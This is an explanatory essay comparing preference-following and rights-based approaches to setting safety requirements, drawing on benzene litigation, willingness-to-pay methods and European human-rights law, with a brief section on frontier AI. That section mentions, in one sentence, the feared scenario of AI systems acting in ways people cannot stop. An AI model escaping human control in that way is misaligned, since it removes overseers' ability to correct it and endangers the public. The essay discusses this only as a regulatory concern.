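# Public preferences or fundamental values: how democracies should regulate risky technologies and set AI safety requirements

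## What a safety requirement decides, and two ways to decide it

Governments limit the dangers of technology by setting safety requirements, which are binding rules on how much risk an activity may impose or what its operator must do to reduce that risk. For example, a rule may limit how much toxic gas a factory releases or require a drug company to test a medicine before selling it. To set any such rule, a government must decide how safe is safe enough. A democratic government can decide this by following what its citizens want, or by protecting the values and rights a democracy stands for, even when citizens are indifferent or disagree.

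### Risk, and the meaning of "safe"

Suppose a company wants to sell a new kind of home battery, and a regulator must decide how safe it has to be first. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft product standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, such as a battery cell that can overheat. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The probability depends on how many people live near the hazard, how often cells overheat, and whether the people nearby can escape or put the fire out. If tests suggest that one battery in 10,000 will start a fire each year, a million batteries will start about 100 fires a year.

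The regulator could require a cut-off switch that prevents nine fires in ten. About ten fires a year would still happen. These are the residual risk, the risk that remains after the maker has taken the required precautions. Alternatively, the regulator could set a risk threshold, a stated level of risk above which nobody may sell the battery, such as one fire a year for every 100,000 batteries. On these invented numbers, both rules allow the same ten fires a year, but the threshold leaves the maker to work out how to meet it.

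Neither rule makes the battery free of risk. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk "which is not tolerable", and they treat "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. They say many people misunderstand "safe" to mean protection from every hazard, and they advise drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet" so that nobody reads the label as a guarantee. William Lowrance wrote in 1976 that "nothing can be absolutely free of risk", so there are only degrees of safety (quoted in EHS Today's *On Acceptable Risk*). A regulator who insisted on zero fires would have to ban the battery, and some households would then keep running petrol generators, which also start fires.

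The U.S. Supreme Court faced the same issue in a 1980 case about benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukemia at high exposures. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the permitted concentration in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1 without finding that 10 was dangerous. Its policy was to presume that no level of a carcinogen is safe unless somebody clearly proves otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could meet. The Court struck down the new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, held that "safe" does not mean "risk-free" and that OSHA first had to find a significant risk. He said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly breathing petrol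 vapour would be fatal.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

The risk from benzene fell in the wide range between one in a billion and one in a thousand. An industry witness had estimated that exposures at the time would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Spread evenly, that is at most one death a year for every 90,000 workers, or a risk of about one in 2,000 for someone who works with benzene for 45 years.

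OSHA refused to rely on this estimate, and Stevens saw three possible reasons. OSHA may have believed that the true number of deaths was higher. That would be a factual dispute, which better studies could in principle resolve. It may have accepted the number and judged that saving two lives every six years was worth the cost of the new limit. Or it may have believed that it owed workers the most protective limit industry could afford, however few lives the limit saved. No study can settle whether either of the last two positions is right. Even a toxicologist who knew exactly how many workers would die at each concentration of benzene would have no special authority on how many deaths are too many.

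Setting a safety requirement always means answering some factual questions, chiefly how likely the harm is and what a precaution would achieve. It also means answering questions of value: which harms count, how much risk is acceptable, who has to bear it, and who must prove what. In teaching material from the Open University, scientists measure risks and explain the uncertainties, while society as a whole decides what is tolerable, with no group holding a privileged position by right.

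The division is less clear in practice because values affect the measurements. Stevens allowed OSHA to use conservative assumptions when it interpreted data on carcinogens, and so to err towards overprotection, as long as reputable scientists supported those assumptions. But an agency that chooses which way to err also chooses who will suffer from its errors, workers or the people who pay for the precautions. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) goes further and calls risk itself a social construct, shaped by uncertainties that are hard to quantify. That seems too strong for the battery, because the number of fires it starts each year is a matter of fact even if nobody knows it. A regulator can state which assumptions she chose out of caution, so that others can dispute the caution separately from the data.

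The burden of proof deserves more attention than it usually gets, since it often decides the case when evidence is thin. Judge Bork, writing for a federal appeals court in 1987, said that current science could not establish a completely safe level of exposure to carcinogens. A manufacturer that has to prove a low dose harmless will therefore lose, and an agency that has to prove the same dose dangerous may well lose too. OSHA had put the burden on industry, and Stevens put it back on OSHA, which had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. But in a drinking-water case from the same year as Bork's opinion, which Environmental Law Reporter's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1987) summarises, the judges upheld recommended levels of zero for five known or probable carcinogens without requiring the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)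 to find a significant risk first. The science of low doses was much the same in the OSHA and EPA disputes, but the statutes were different.

To illustrate the question of who bears the risk, the decision scientist Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, imagines two people living at the fence of a chemical plant. One is a middle-aged employee who moved there for the cheap housing and short commute. The other is a child whose parents could not afford to leave when the plant arrived. A limit of, say, a one-in-a-million chance of death over 70 years treats them identically, though only the employee gets anything in return. Fischhoff proposes that a technology's risk is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. An analyst who adds up gains and losses across the whole population would accept a technology with a large net benefit, even if it left a few people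 near the fence worse off.

EPA looked for a single acceptable level of risk and concluded that no fixed level was acceptable in all cases. The answer also depended on other factors, including whether people had accepted the risk voluntarily, whether the damage was reversible, and what the activity was good for. Fischhoff explains that a single level is attractive because officials would resolve the value questions when they set it, and technical staff could then check compliance mechanically. But the levels US regulators have accepted vary with those other factors. A volume from the National Academies Press lists 3 in 1,000 for emissions from zinc-oxide plants and 5 in 10,000 for radon from uranium mill waste, both far above the one in a million in Fischhoff's example. Fischhoff thinks it would be a worse sign if agencies made identical demands of very different technologies.

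A regulator cannot avoid these questions by declining to make a rule. Without a rule for the battery, the maker sets the level of risk, at 100 fires a year. Massachusetts limited benzene to 35 parts per million in the 1940s, a private standards institute agreed on 10 in 1969, and the federal government adopted that figure in 1971. When the Court rejected the stricter limit, the limit for workers remained 10 parts per million. OSHA had also made a decision about the risk to some 795,000 petrol-station employees when it left them out of its new rule.

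Vague rules have a similar effect. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) describes how European authorities insisted that makers of medical devices reduce risks "as far as possible", regardless of cost. The draft of the EU's AI law later used the same wording. The bodies that certify devices reported that they no longer knew when a maker could stop reducing risks. Some consultants told clients to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. Companies still decided how much residual risk was acceptable, but outsiders could no longer see how.

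### The two approaches

Preference-responsive regulation bases the strictness of a safety requirement on what citizens want, as shown by their votes, survey answers, choices or willingness to pay (the most a person would give up for a stated benefit). Value-promoting regulation bases it on what best protects fundamental values and rights, whether or not citizens currently ask for that protection. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have defended versions of each position under other names.

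ISO/IEC define tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society", which is compatible with both approaches. Those values could be whatever a good survey would find this year, or the commitments a society has written into its constitution and laws, which a survey might contradict. Suppose that most citizens know about the fires and would still rather have a cheaper battery without the switch. A preference-responsive regulator then has a strong reason not to require the switch. A value-promoting regulator asks whether the tenant upstairs, who never bought a battery, has a claim to protection that the majority's preference for low prices cannot override.

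The two approaches can lead to different decisions even when everybody agrees on the facts, as they do about the number of fires in that example. The contrast between them therefore differs from the familiar one between the public and experts, because laypeople and scientists mostly disagree about what is true. Both approaches need experts, either to find out what citizens want or to work out which precaution would protect the tenant.

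The choice between following public preferences and promoting fundamental values is separate from the question of who should decide, elected representatives or experts. In 1970 an elected Congress told the Secretary of Labor to set standards for toxic materials so that, as far as feasible, "no employee will suffer material impairment of health", even after a working life of exposure. Congress made no exception for workers who would take the risk for higher pay, so this was a value-promoting rule with a democratic origin. Fischhoff, by contrast, wants citizens' own views of risks and benefits to govern, but he thinks it impossible to ask everyone about everything, because an informed answer takes a long interview. Analysts would have to work from general guidance about the trade-offs most people would accept. He concedes that his scheme is "for the people" but "cannot be by the people". Justice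 William Rehnquist raised the question of who should decide in the benzene case, where he voted against the limit because Congress had not told the Secretary where on the scale of safety to stop. He could have made the same objection to a law that told the Secretary only to follow public opinion.

Neither approach always produces the stricter rule. *Democratic Decision Making and the Psychology of Risk* (Christiansen and Hallsson, 2017) cites a 2015 Pew Research Center survey in which 37% of US adults, against 88% of scientists, agreed that genetically modified food is safe to eat. A government that followed the public here would restrict such food more tightly than one that set out to protect health and relied on the scientists' evidence. On climate change, half of US adults accepted that human activity is warming the planet, against 87% of scientists, so a government that waited for public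 demand would probably have set looser limits on emissions than one that treated protecting life and health as its duty. Both examples involve an inference, since Pew asked people what they believed and not which rules they wanted.

### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Among possible catastrophes, researchers and governments mainly fear that such a model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, that attackers could use it to disable vital computer networks, and that AI systems could begin to act in ways people cannot stop. Some researchers count this loss of control as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Habli thinks the field dwells too much on existential threats and plays down more pressing dangers, though he too warns that uncontrolled use could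 have catastrophic consequences. He defines AI safety in the classic way, as freedom from "unacceptable risk of harm", and regards acceptability as a social rather than technical notion.

OSHA could consult decades of medical evidence on benzene, including a study that found seven excess leukemia deaths among about 600 workers over 25 years. Frontier AI has no accident record of that length. The models are only a few years old, developers keep replacing them with ones that can do new things, and the worst outcomes have not happened, so nobody can calculate their frequency from past cases. Habli adds that developers present these models as fit for almost any purpose, so there is no definite setting in which to estimate the chance of harm, and that the businesses deploying them often lack the access to the model and its training data needed for an accurate estimate. A regulator of frontier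 AI therefore has to decide how much risk to accept, and who must prove what, well before anyone can supply figures as good as those OSHA and the benzene industry disputed.

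## Regulation that follows public preferences

A regulator could follow public preferences in at least four ways, which can lead to opposite decisions. In the home battery example, she could obey an electoral mandate and require the cut-off switch because the governing party promised it before winning the election. She could track opinion and drop the requirement once polls show that the public opposes it. She could add up what people would pay for the extra safety. Or she could act on people's considered preferences, meaning the ones they have, or would have, after learning the facts and thinking them through.

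These can differ widely. Suppose a million people own one battery each, and the switch adds $80 a year to the cost of a battery. 400,000 owners would pay up to $270 a year for the switch, and the other 600,000 would pay up to $20. In a vote, 60% would reject the switch. But together the owners would pay up to $120 million a year for something that costs $80 million, so a regulator who added up willingness to pay would require it. And if many of the 600,000 don't know that the cells can overheat, they might vote the other way after reading the fire statistics.

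Christiansen and Hallsson point out that "opinion" could mean answers to polls, the demands of citizens who take an active part in debate, or whatever policymakers believe the public wants. Their own ideal is a version of considered preferences, meaning what people would want if their factual beliefs were true. A regulator may be confident that an owner who thinks batteries never catch fire would change her mind about the switch if she knew better, but it is much harder to say what she would want instead. She might want this switch, a cheaper smoke alarm or a ban on batteries in flats. The only sure way to find out would be to get every citizen to believe the facts and then rerun the whole democratic process, which nobody can do.

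### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long argued about a similar choice facing elected representatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* distinguishes delegates, who follow their constituents' preferences, from trustees, who follow their own judgement. The standard example of a trustee is Edmund Burke, who represented Bristol in the eighteenth century and held that a member, once chosen, belonged to Parliament and not to Bristol. Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, traces this view to Burke's belief that politicians represent interests and that these interests are objectively real. If that is right, a wise member can work out what is good for Bristol without asking its voters.

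Pitkin imagines a man called Jones who is bad with numbers and sends someone to a financial conference in his place. His representative has to do either what Jones would want or what is best for him, rather than what he would do himself, because he would give up on the figures and probably decide badly. Much safety regulation is similar. Few people who buy a battery could understand its test data, so a regulator who decided as they would would serve them poorly.

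Pitkin lists several positions between the extremes. A strict delegate acts only on explicit instructions. A looser one uses her discretion on routine matters but consults her constituents before doing anything new or controversial, or acts as she thinks they would wish until they tell her otherwise. A representative closer to the trustee does what she thinks best except where she made a campaign promise. Pitkin thinks the question, as usually put, cannot be answered consistently. The meaning of representation sets only outer limits, and where people stand within them depends on how they see political questions and how capable they think rulers and ruled are.

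Preference-responsive regulation is close to the delegate's end of this range, but a trustee who judged that people are usually right about their own interests could adopt it too. A regulator is one step further from the voters than Pitkin's representatives, because voters elect legislators, who instruct the regulator through a statute that may be decades old.

### Three arguments for following preferences

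One argument for following public preferences starts from the fact that people share risks. Whatever level of safety the regulator picks, the owner of a battery and the tenant upstairs live with the same chance of a fire in their building. They may disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and no study can prove either of them wrong. If neither has more authority on the question, a decision that binds them both should give their views equal weight. An official who sets the limit according to her own view gives that view more weight than anyone else's.

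The best objection is that people rarely share risks equally. Thousands of people who enjoy the chemical plant's cheap products and live miles away can outvote the parents of the child at its fence every time, even though everyone has one vote. A defender could reply that votes should count for more where more is at stake, or that the majority may choose only among rules that guarantee everyone some minimum of safety. Both changes are sensible, but someone has to set the weights or the minimum, and another equal vote would raise the same problem. The argument is therefore a stronger case against officials imposing their own tastes than for letting a majority impose any risk it likes. It also doesn't support adding up people's willingness to pay, because that can give people with more money more influence.

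The argument from self-government starts from the fact that regulation is coercive. The state will fine a battery maker who leaves out a required switch, and owners will have to pay for the switch whether they want it or not. On this view, people who live under enforced rules are free only if they have in some sense authored those rules. In a country of millions, most citizens will never draft a rule, so they can be authors only if their wishes affect what the rules require. A regulator who would set the same limit whatever citizens wanted denies them that influence, even if the limit is a good one.

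But a people can also govern itself by making commitments. When Congress told the Secretary of Labor in 1970 to protect workers' health as far as feasible, the citizens' representatives had decided the matter. A Secretary who relaxed a limit because the polls had moved would disobey them. One reply is that old laws bind citizens who had no part in passing them, so living citizens must be able to change them. Also, a phrase like "as far as feasible" leaves gaps that someone must fill with their own judgement, and present-day citizens have a better claim to do that than the regulator. This reply holds where the statute is vague, but where it is clear, self-government is better served by following the statute than the polls until the legislature changes it.

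The claim that people know their own good is weaker, because it treats preferences only as evidence of what is good for them. What a little extra safety is worth to someone depends on what she would have to give up for it. One owner can easily spare $80 for the switch, while another needs the money for a dentist. Each normally knows better than any regulator what the switch is worth to her. If regulation is supposed to make people's lives go better as they see it, the regulator should rely on what they know.

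People can know what they care about and still be wrong about the danger, and their mistaken fears then produce preferences that serve them badly. Cost-benefit analysis tries to solve this problem by asking people how much they value safety and scientists how much safety a precaution would provide. Another problem arises when the danger falls on someone else, since the owner is no expert on what is good for the tenant upstairs. The regulator can ask the tenant too, but she then needs a principle for combining the two answers.

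### Inferring preferences from the risks people accept

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to find out how much safety people want by looking at the risks they already lived with, a method known as revealed preferences. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, he assumed that society had reached acceptable balances between technology's benefits and its social costs by trial, error and correction. He also assumed that accident records would show consistent patterns, and that they would last long enough to help predict what people would accept in future.

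Starr compared the risk of death from various activities with estimates of their monetary benefit. He concluded that the public accepts about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones, and that the acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could carry eight times the risk. He also suggested that people use the risk of dying from disease as a psychological yardstick for other risks. If all this were true, a regulator could use a graph of risk against benefit to find an acceptable level of risk.

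Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalyzed Starr's data and found that his results depended heavily on how he had handled the data. Part of his evidence for the cube law came from miners, whose wages rose with the danger of their work. But a miner would earn something even in a safe job. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour as pay for the work itself, the remaining pay rose roughly linearly with risk. They also noted that larger coal mines generally paid more than smaller ones despite having fewer accidents.

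Starr's other evidence was weaker still. He based his curve for involuntary risks on four points, for motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. The position of the last point was arbitrary because he had assigned no benefit to natural hazards. Without it, the best fit was roughly a sixth power, compared with a power of 1.8 for voluntary activities. These two curves cross, so there is no constant ratio of 1,000 between them. Starr's method put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 a person, while another method that Otway and Cohen thought reasonable put it at about $100 at most. Otway and Cohen also say that Starr attached proper caveats to his findings and that other people had quoted them as if they were laws.

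The main difficulty, which better data would not have removed, is inferring what people want from what they put up with. The parents at the fence put up with the chemical plant because they could not afford to move. Their staying shows only that they preferred it to the alternatives they had, and a regulator who treats it as approval will expose them to more such risks. Otway and Cohen point out that people also make choices on poor information. Accident records do not show how dangerous people thought an activity was at the time.

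Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, describe how such doubts led researchers to ask people for their views instead. In 1978 they and two colleagues had 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and say how much risk would be acceptable. The participants thought most of the current risks were too high and saw little systematic relation between an activity's existing risks and its benefits. But they would accept more risk where the benefits were greater, and on this point they agreed with Starr.

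According to Slovic and colleagues, later surveys also found that people considered most current risks too high. This counts against the assumption that society has already found the right balance, at least if "right" means what people want. Acceptance seemed to depend not only on whether a risk was voluntary, as Starr emphasized, but also on how familiar the hazard was, whether people could control it, how fairly its risks fell, and whether it could kill many people at once.

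Surveys also have weaknesses. Seventy-six members of one organisation do not represent the public, and answers can be unstable when people have given a technology little thought. More importantly, participants can say that a risk should be lower without giving anything up. They can ask for safer cars, power stations and food, but if a regulator requires all three, someone has to pay for them.

### Willingness to pay and the value of a statistical life

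Economists deal with this by asking how much people would pay. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs* describes the procedure as an imaginary ballot. The government tells each household how a programme would affect its own safety and the safety of those it cares about, and the household writes down the most it would pay for it. The programme's benefit is the sum of these amounts.

The home battery can serve as an example. Suppose that one in nine of the 90 fires that the switch prevents each year would have killed someone, and that only owners are at risk. The switch then averts ten deaths a year among the million owners, and each owner's yearly risk of death falls by 1 in 100,000. The owners would pay $120 each on average, or $120 million in total. Dividing by the ten deaths gives $12 million for each death averted, which is the value of a statistical life. The same figure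 follows from a single average owner:

$$\text{value of a statistical life} = \frac{\text{willingness to pay}}{\text{reduction in risk}} = \frac{\$120}{1/100{,}000} = \$12\text{ million}$$

EPA has considered replacing the name because it suggests that somebody has put a price on a human being. Its *Mortality Risk Valuation* stresses that the figure is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. An owner who would spend $120 on the switch would probably give everything she had to get out of a burning flat. The $12 million summarises what many people would pay for a small change in a small risk, and analysts should not use it for anything else.

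No government sends out the imaginary ballot. EPA (2024) says the value should ideally reflect how the people affected by a policy value reducing that type of risk. For a suburban waste site that causes cancer, analysts would find out what the people exposed to it would pay to avoid cancer. They seldom have the time or money for this, so they borrow estimates from existing studies. EPA's standard figure derives from a review of 26 studies, five based on surveys of people's valuations and 21 on wage data.

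The wage studies revive Starr's idea but apply it to individual workers instead of society as a whole. The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life* reports a typical result, in which American workers who face an extra yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000 earn about $61 more a year, implying a value of $6.1 million per life. Economists can compare many jobs and workers this way, so they have much more data than Starr's four points. But the miners in the larger pits, who had better pay and fewer accidents, show how much besides risk affects wages. The extra pay an adult accepts to work in a mine may also be a poor guide to what a family would pay to keep poison out of its water.

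The estimates have varied widely. In 1983 EPA reported a range from $0.7 million to $12.9 million in 2001 prices. Averting ten deaths would therefore be worth between $7 million and $129 million, so the $80 million switch could cost far more than its benefit or much less, depending on the estimate used. EPA later adopted a central estimate of $7.4 million in 2006 prices. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the value at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, after adjusting for rising prices and real incomes.

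Cost-benefit analysis uses these values to decide whether a rule is worthwhile. The switch passes because its benefits of $120 million exceed its costs of $80 million. The 600,000 owners who would have paid only $20 for it lose $60 each, or $36 million in total. The other 400,000 gain $190 each, or $76 million. The winners could compensate the losers and still be $40 million better off. But they don't have to, and EPA itself says that the test leaves out who gains and who loses, so officials also need other information. The test can also mislead when projects are large enough to change the whole economy, as Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* for societies that face several catastrophes at once.

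### Income, citizenship and injustice

Willingness to pay depends on how much money people have. Suppose residents of a rich town would each pay $200 to cut their yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000, while residents of a poor town would pay $50, though both groups may want to live equally. An analyst using these figures would value a statistical life at $20 million in the rich town and $5 million in the poor one. If an air filter with this effect cost $80 a person in each town, she would recommend it only for the rich town.

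EPA's guidance avoids this result by recommending a single figure for everyone, whatever their age or income. At $12 million, the filter passes in both towns. Most people would call that fairer, and if a factory owner pays for the filters, it surely is. But if the residents pay, those in the poor town must spend $80 on something worth $50 to them, and they might have preferred the money. Christiansen and Hallsson report that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who defends cost-benefit analysis, considers it a shortcoming of current practice that it neglects such individual differences. He is right that a single figure is less responsive to preferences. Officials who use one put equal treatment ahead of what each person would pay, which already moves them some way towards value-promoting regulation. The Department of Transportation raises its figure as the country grows richer, so it lets income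 affect the value of safety from one year to the next.

The philosopher Mark Sagoff makes a different criticism, which would apply even if everyone had the same income. He distinguishes what people want as consumers from what they judge right as citizens. A woman might buy the cheapest battery in the shop and then vote for a law that takes it off the market. Her choices are consistent because she was thinking about her budget when she shopped and about what anyone should be allowed to do to their neighbours when she voted. An economist who looks only at her purchases will miss her judgement as a citizen.

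Some evidence suggests that people resist answering the second kind of question in money. Christiansen and Hallsson describe surveys in which many participants gave protest answers, saying they would pay nothing, naming an implausibly large sum, or refusing to name one. These participants seem to reject the idea of valuing a public good by what people will pay for it. Someone who writes "$0" may well think clean water is extremely important and believe that the polluter should pay for it. Analysts usually discard protest answers, which leaves a sample of people who are comfortable with the method.

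Economists can reply that they can count concern for others. EPA notes that many people would pay more for a programme that protects others as well as themselves, and it has looked at ways of including these altruistic preferences. That would count the owner's willingness to spend another $10 to keep the tenant safe, but not her belief that the tenant has a right to be safe. Such a belief can be true or false, and people defend it with reasons, so it makes little sense to measure it in dollars. Sagoff's distinction is a weaker objection to preference-responsive regulation in general, since a regulator can follow what people say as citizens when they vote or deliberate. Even citizens who say that safety is beyond price still have to decide who will pay for the switch, and it would help them to know what the people paying think it is worth.

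A third problem, which affects votes and surveys as much as payments, is that people can adapt their preferences to unjust circumstances, as the political theorist Jon Elster and Sunstein's essay "Preferences and Politics" both point out. Someone who has breathed bad air all her life, and has never seen a complaint succeed, may stop wanting anything better. A worker whose only other choice is unemployment may take a dangerous job for very little extra pay. If analysts use his wage to estimate the value of safety, their estimate will be low, and the regulator will end up using the effects of an injustice to justify leaving it in place.

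This criticism should be applied carefully, because officials could use it to dismiss any preference they dislike. Everyone's preferences have causes, and some people do care less about risk than about money. A reasonable test is whether the person would keep the preference if they had better options and knew how others lived. The woman who has got used to bad air might want it cleaned up after a year somewhere else, while a keen mountaineer would go on climbing. The test appeals to considered preferences, so someone who favours preference-responsive regulation can accept it. But the regulator must still decide which circumstances were unjust enough to justify suspicion, and she cannot learn that from the preferences in question.

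### Whose probabilities?

Cost-benefit analysis follows public preferences only in part, because it takes its values from the public but its probabilities from officials. Suppose battery owners believed the switch would cut their yearly risk of death by 1 in 10,000, ten times the true figure. At $12 million per statistical life, that cut would be worth $1,200 a year to them, so they would demand the switch even if it cost $500. An analyst would multiply the same $12 million by the official estimate of ten deaths and reject any switch that cost more than $120, including the $500 one the owners demanded.

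Sunstein sees this as a strength, since the analyst gives people what they would want if they knew the facts. That is a good answer when the facts are clear, but often scientists can offer only a range. Christiansen and Hallsson give the example of a pesticide that carries a yearly risk of death between one in a million and one in two million, and they argue that experts have no special authority to choose a figure within the range. If the switch costs $80 million and averts between five and ten deaths a year, a benefit of $60 million to $120 million, the choice of figure determines whether the benefits exceed the cost. An official who picks the higher figure out of caution has made the sort of value judgement that OSHA made about benzene, and she cannot learn from wage studies whether the public agrees.

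Relying on the public's valuations also lets its factual errors back in. A worker asks for extra pay according to how dangerous he thinks the job is. If he underestimates the danger, he will settle for less, and an economist who divides his extra pay by the true risk will underestimate how much he values his life. Christiansen and Hallsson argue more generally that the biases that distort people's estimates of risk probably also distort their answers about willingness to pay. So it is hard in practice to separate the public's values from the scientists' facts.

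Officials also decide whose preferences to count. Small children have no income and no opinion about a risk of 1 in 100,000, so officials have to choose a value for them. In 2023 the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed using twice the adult figure for children. The economist W. Kip Viscusi, whose wage studies underlie many official estimates, objected that there was "no sound rationale" for this. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites his comment.

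According to EPA, most American environmental statutes do not require cost-benefit analysis, and the air quality provisions of the Clean Air Act prohibit it. A regulator who tried to follow the public's preferences by basing an air quality standard on willingness to pay would be disobeying the public's elected representatives.

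## Regulation that promotes fundamental values and rights

A value-promoting regulator begins with what a democracy owes each of its members. Life and bodily security come first, since most of the harms the regulator deals with are deaths, injuries and illnesses. Equality matters in deciding who bears the risk that remains. Liberty is often a reason against a rule, since a woman who lives alone in a detached house can fairly say that buying a cheap battery without a cut-off switch is her own business. Citizens also need free speech, honest elections and accurate information to govern themselves, so the regulator would be concerned about a technology that undermined these even if it never injured anyone.

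A regulator needs to draw values from a source that her fellow citizens have reason to accept. She can't simply pick the ones she likes, because her convictions have no more authority than anyone else's.

### Where a regulator can find the values

The most obvious source of fundamental values is the law, especially constitutions and human-rights treaties. Adopting these usually required broader support than passing an ordinary statute, and judges have since applied them to many disputes. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2024) argues that this case law has made fundamental rights considerably more concrete. Rights also bind governments, unlike the ethical guidelines that universities, companies and campaign groups have written for AI.

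A regulator can also look for values that nearly everyone shares. The policy scholar Barry Bozeman calls these public values, meaning a society's consensus about citizens' rights, their obligations and the principles of government. His co-author John P. Nelson, in Issues in Science and Technology's *What Do We Want From AI?* (2026), finds them in statutes, court decisions, monuments and songs. Nelson also cites Bozeman's survey of more than 2,000 US citizens, in which over 90% supported freedom of speech and religion, physical liberty, equal access to civil rights, gender equality, and physical safety and security. Over 80% supported privacy, economic opportunity, access to health care and the protection of minority interests.

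Nelson thinks that people's opinions about particular proposals may change as they learn more about a new technology, while the fundamental values behind those opinions tend to last. He and Bozeman judge new technologies by nine values: civil liberties, equal rights, democratic governance, the rule of law, national security, public safety, widely shared prosperity, public health and environmental health.

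Agreement on a list of values does not settle which should take priority when they conflict. Bozeman (2019), in *Public values*, also gave people short descriptions of decisions and found that their responses were inconsistent. Someone can support both privacy and public safety in a questionnaire without having thought about which should give way. A deeper problem arises if the values get their authority from the survey. If support for protecting minority interests fell from over 80% to 40%, a regulator who then stopped protecting minorities would still be following public preferences, but with a delay.

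A regulator could avoid that problem by relying on a philosophical theory. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that citizens and officials who settle questions of basic justice should give reasons that others could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens, whatever their religion or philosophy. He called this public reason. Rawls did not think most laws on pollution raised questions of basic justice, so anyone who applies public reason to a chemical plant has to argue that a grave risk to a few people's lives does raise such a question. That seems right for a child who lives next to the plant. But other philosophers reject Rawls's theory altogether, and a regulator who adopts it takes a side in that dispute on everyone's behalf.

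Enacted law, surveys and theories all include life and physical safety among fundamental values, so someone who regulates batteries will rarely have to choose among the three. Where they differ, enacted law has the best claim to guide regulators, because citizens' representatives adopted it and can change it. Surveys and theories are more useful for interpreting the law's vague words.

### Promoting a value and respecting a right

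A regulator who promotes life tries to minimize deaths, and will accept some deaths in one place to prevent more elsewhere. A regulator who respects each person's right to life accepts a limit on what anyone may do to a particular person, even if exceeding it would reduce the total number of deaths. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such limits "side constraints" because they restrict how people may pursue their goals and are not goals to weigh against others.

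Suppose a plant uses a toxic gas to sterilise surgical instruments, and this prevents 200 fatal infections a year in the country's hospitals. The gas sometimes leaks. Each of the 100 people who live beside the plant has a 1 in 500 chance of dying from the gas each year, so on average one of them dies every five years. A filter would cut that chance to 1 in 20,000 but cost £2 million a year, or about £10 million for each death prevented.

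A regulator who only promotes life will keep the plant open, but she may well not require the filter. If hospitals could save ten patients a year with the same £2 million, she would prefer the money to go to them. A neighbour of the plant can reply that over 50 years she has nearly a 10% chance of dying for other people's benefit, and that nobody may impose so much risk on her. The patients' lives matter too, but saving them does not reduce her risk. A regulator who accepts the neighbour's claim will require the filter, even though the money could save more lives in hospitals.

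The two regulators differ less if the one who promotes values counts equality among them. She could treat a neighbour's death as worse than a death in the general population, because the neighbours already carry most of the risk. If she gave neighbours' deaths enough extra weight, the filter would pass. But enough saved patients can outweigh any finite weight, whereas a true limit does not depend on the number of patients.

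If everyone had a right not to face any lethal risk from others, nobody could drive a car. The right has to be narrower, perhaps a right against risks above a certain level, or against risks that others could reasonably have reduced. Such a right gets harder to defend if no filter exists and closing the plant would cause 200 deaths a year. Many defenders of rights would at some point allow the risk to exceed the limit, but they would first want the government to try other solutions, such as offering the 100 neighbours a good price for their houses.

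European courts have a procedure for such conflicts. As Orwat and colleagues describe it, a government that restricts a fundamental right needs a legal basis and a legitimate aim. It must also show that no less intrusive alternative is available, that the restriction is proportionate to the aim, and that the essence of the right remains intact. The plant serves a legitimate aim, but an affordable filter would be a less intrusive alternative, so operating without one is hard to justify. A few rights, above all human dignity, cannot be balanced against other aims in this way.

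### The state's duty to protect life

European human-rights law requires the government to protect the plant's neighbours, even though the plant belongs to a company. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to protect life by law, and judges have read this as a duty to regulate dangerous activities, whoever runs them.

In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people in the houses below. Experts had warned of the danger two years earlier. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life. Under the ruling, a state must have rules suited to the particular danger, on matters such as licensing and supervision, and must inform the people who live nearby. The Court held the government responsible even though the residents had built their houses without permission, which a regulator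 who inferred preferences from behaviour might have taken as a sign that they found the risk acceptable.

Not every country recognises the duty in this form. The US Supreme Court held in 1989 that the constitutional guarantee of due process does not generally oblige a state to protect people from private violence. American regulators get most of their duties to protect life from statutes, such as the 1970 law on toxic materials in the workplace. Even the European Court of Human Rights lets governments choose how to meet the duty and does not demand the impossible. It can hold that a government did too little about a rubbish tip, but an official cannot work out from that ruling whether a 1 in 20,000 risk is low enough.

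### The Health and Safety Executive's limits

In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes three ways of judging a risk. A utility-based criterion compares the benefits of a precaution with its cost. A technology-based criterion judges the risk by whether the operator uses state-of-the-art controls. An equity-based criterion assumes that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. In practice, this usually becomes a limit on the risk to which anyone may be exposed, whatever the benefits of the activity.

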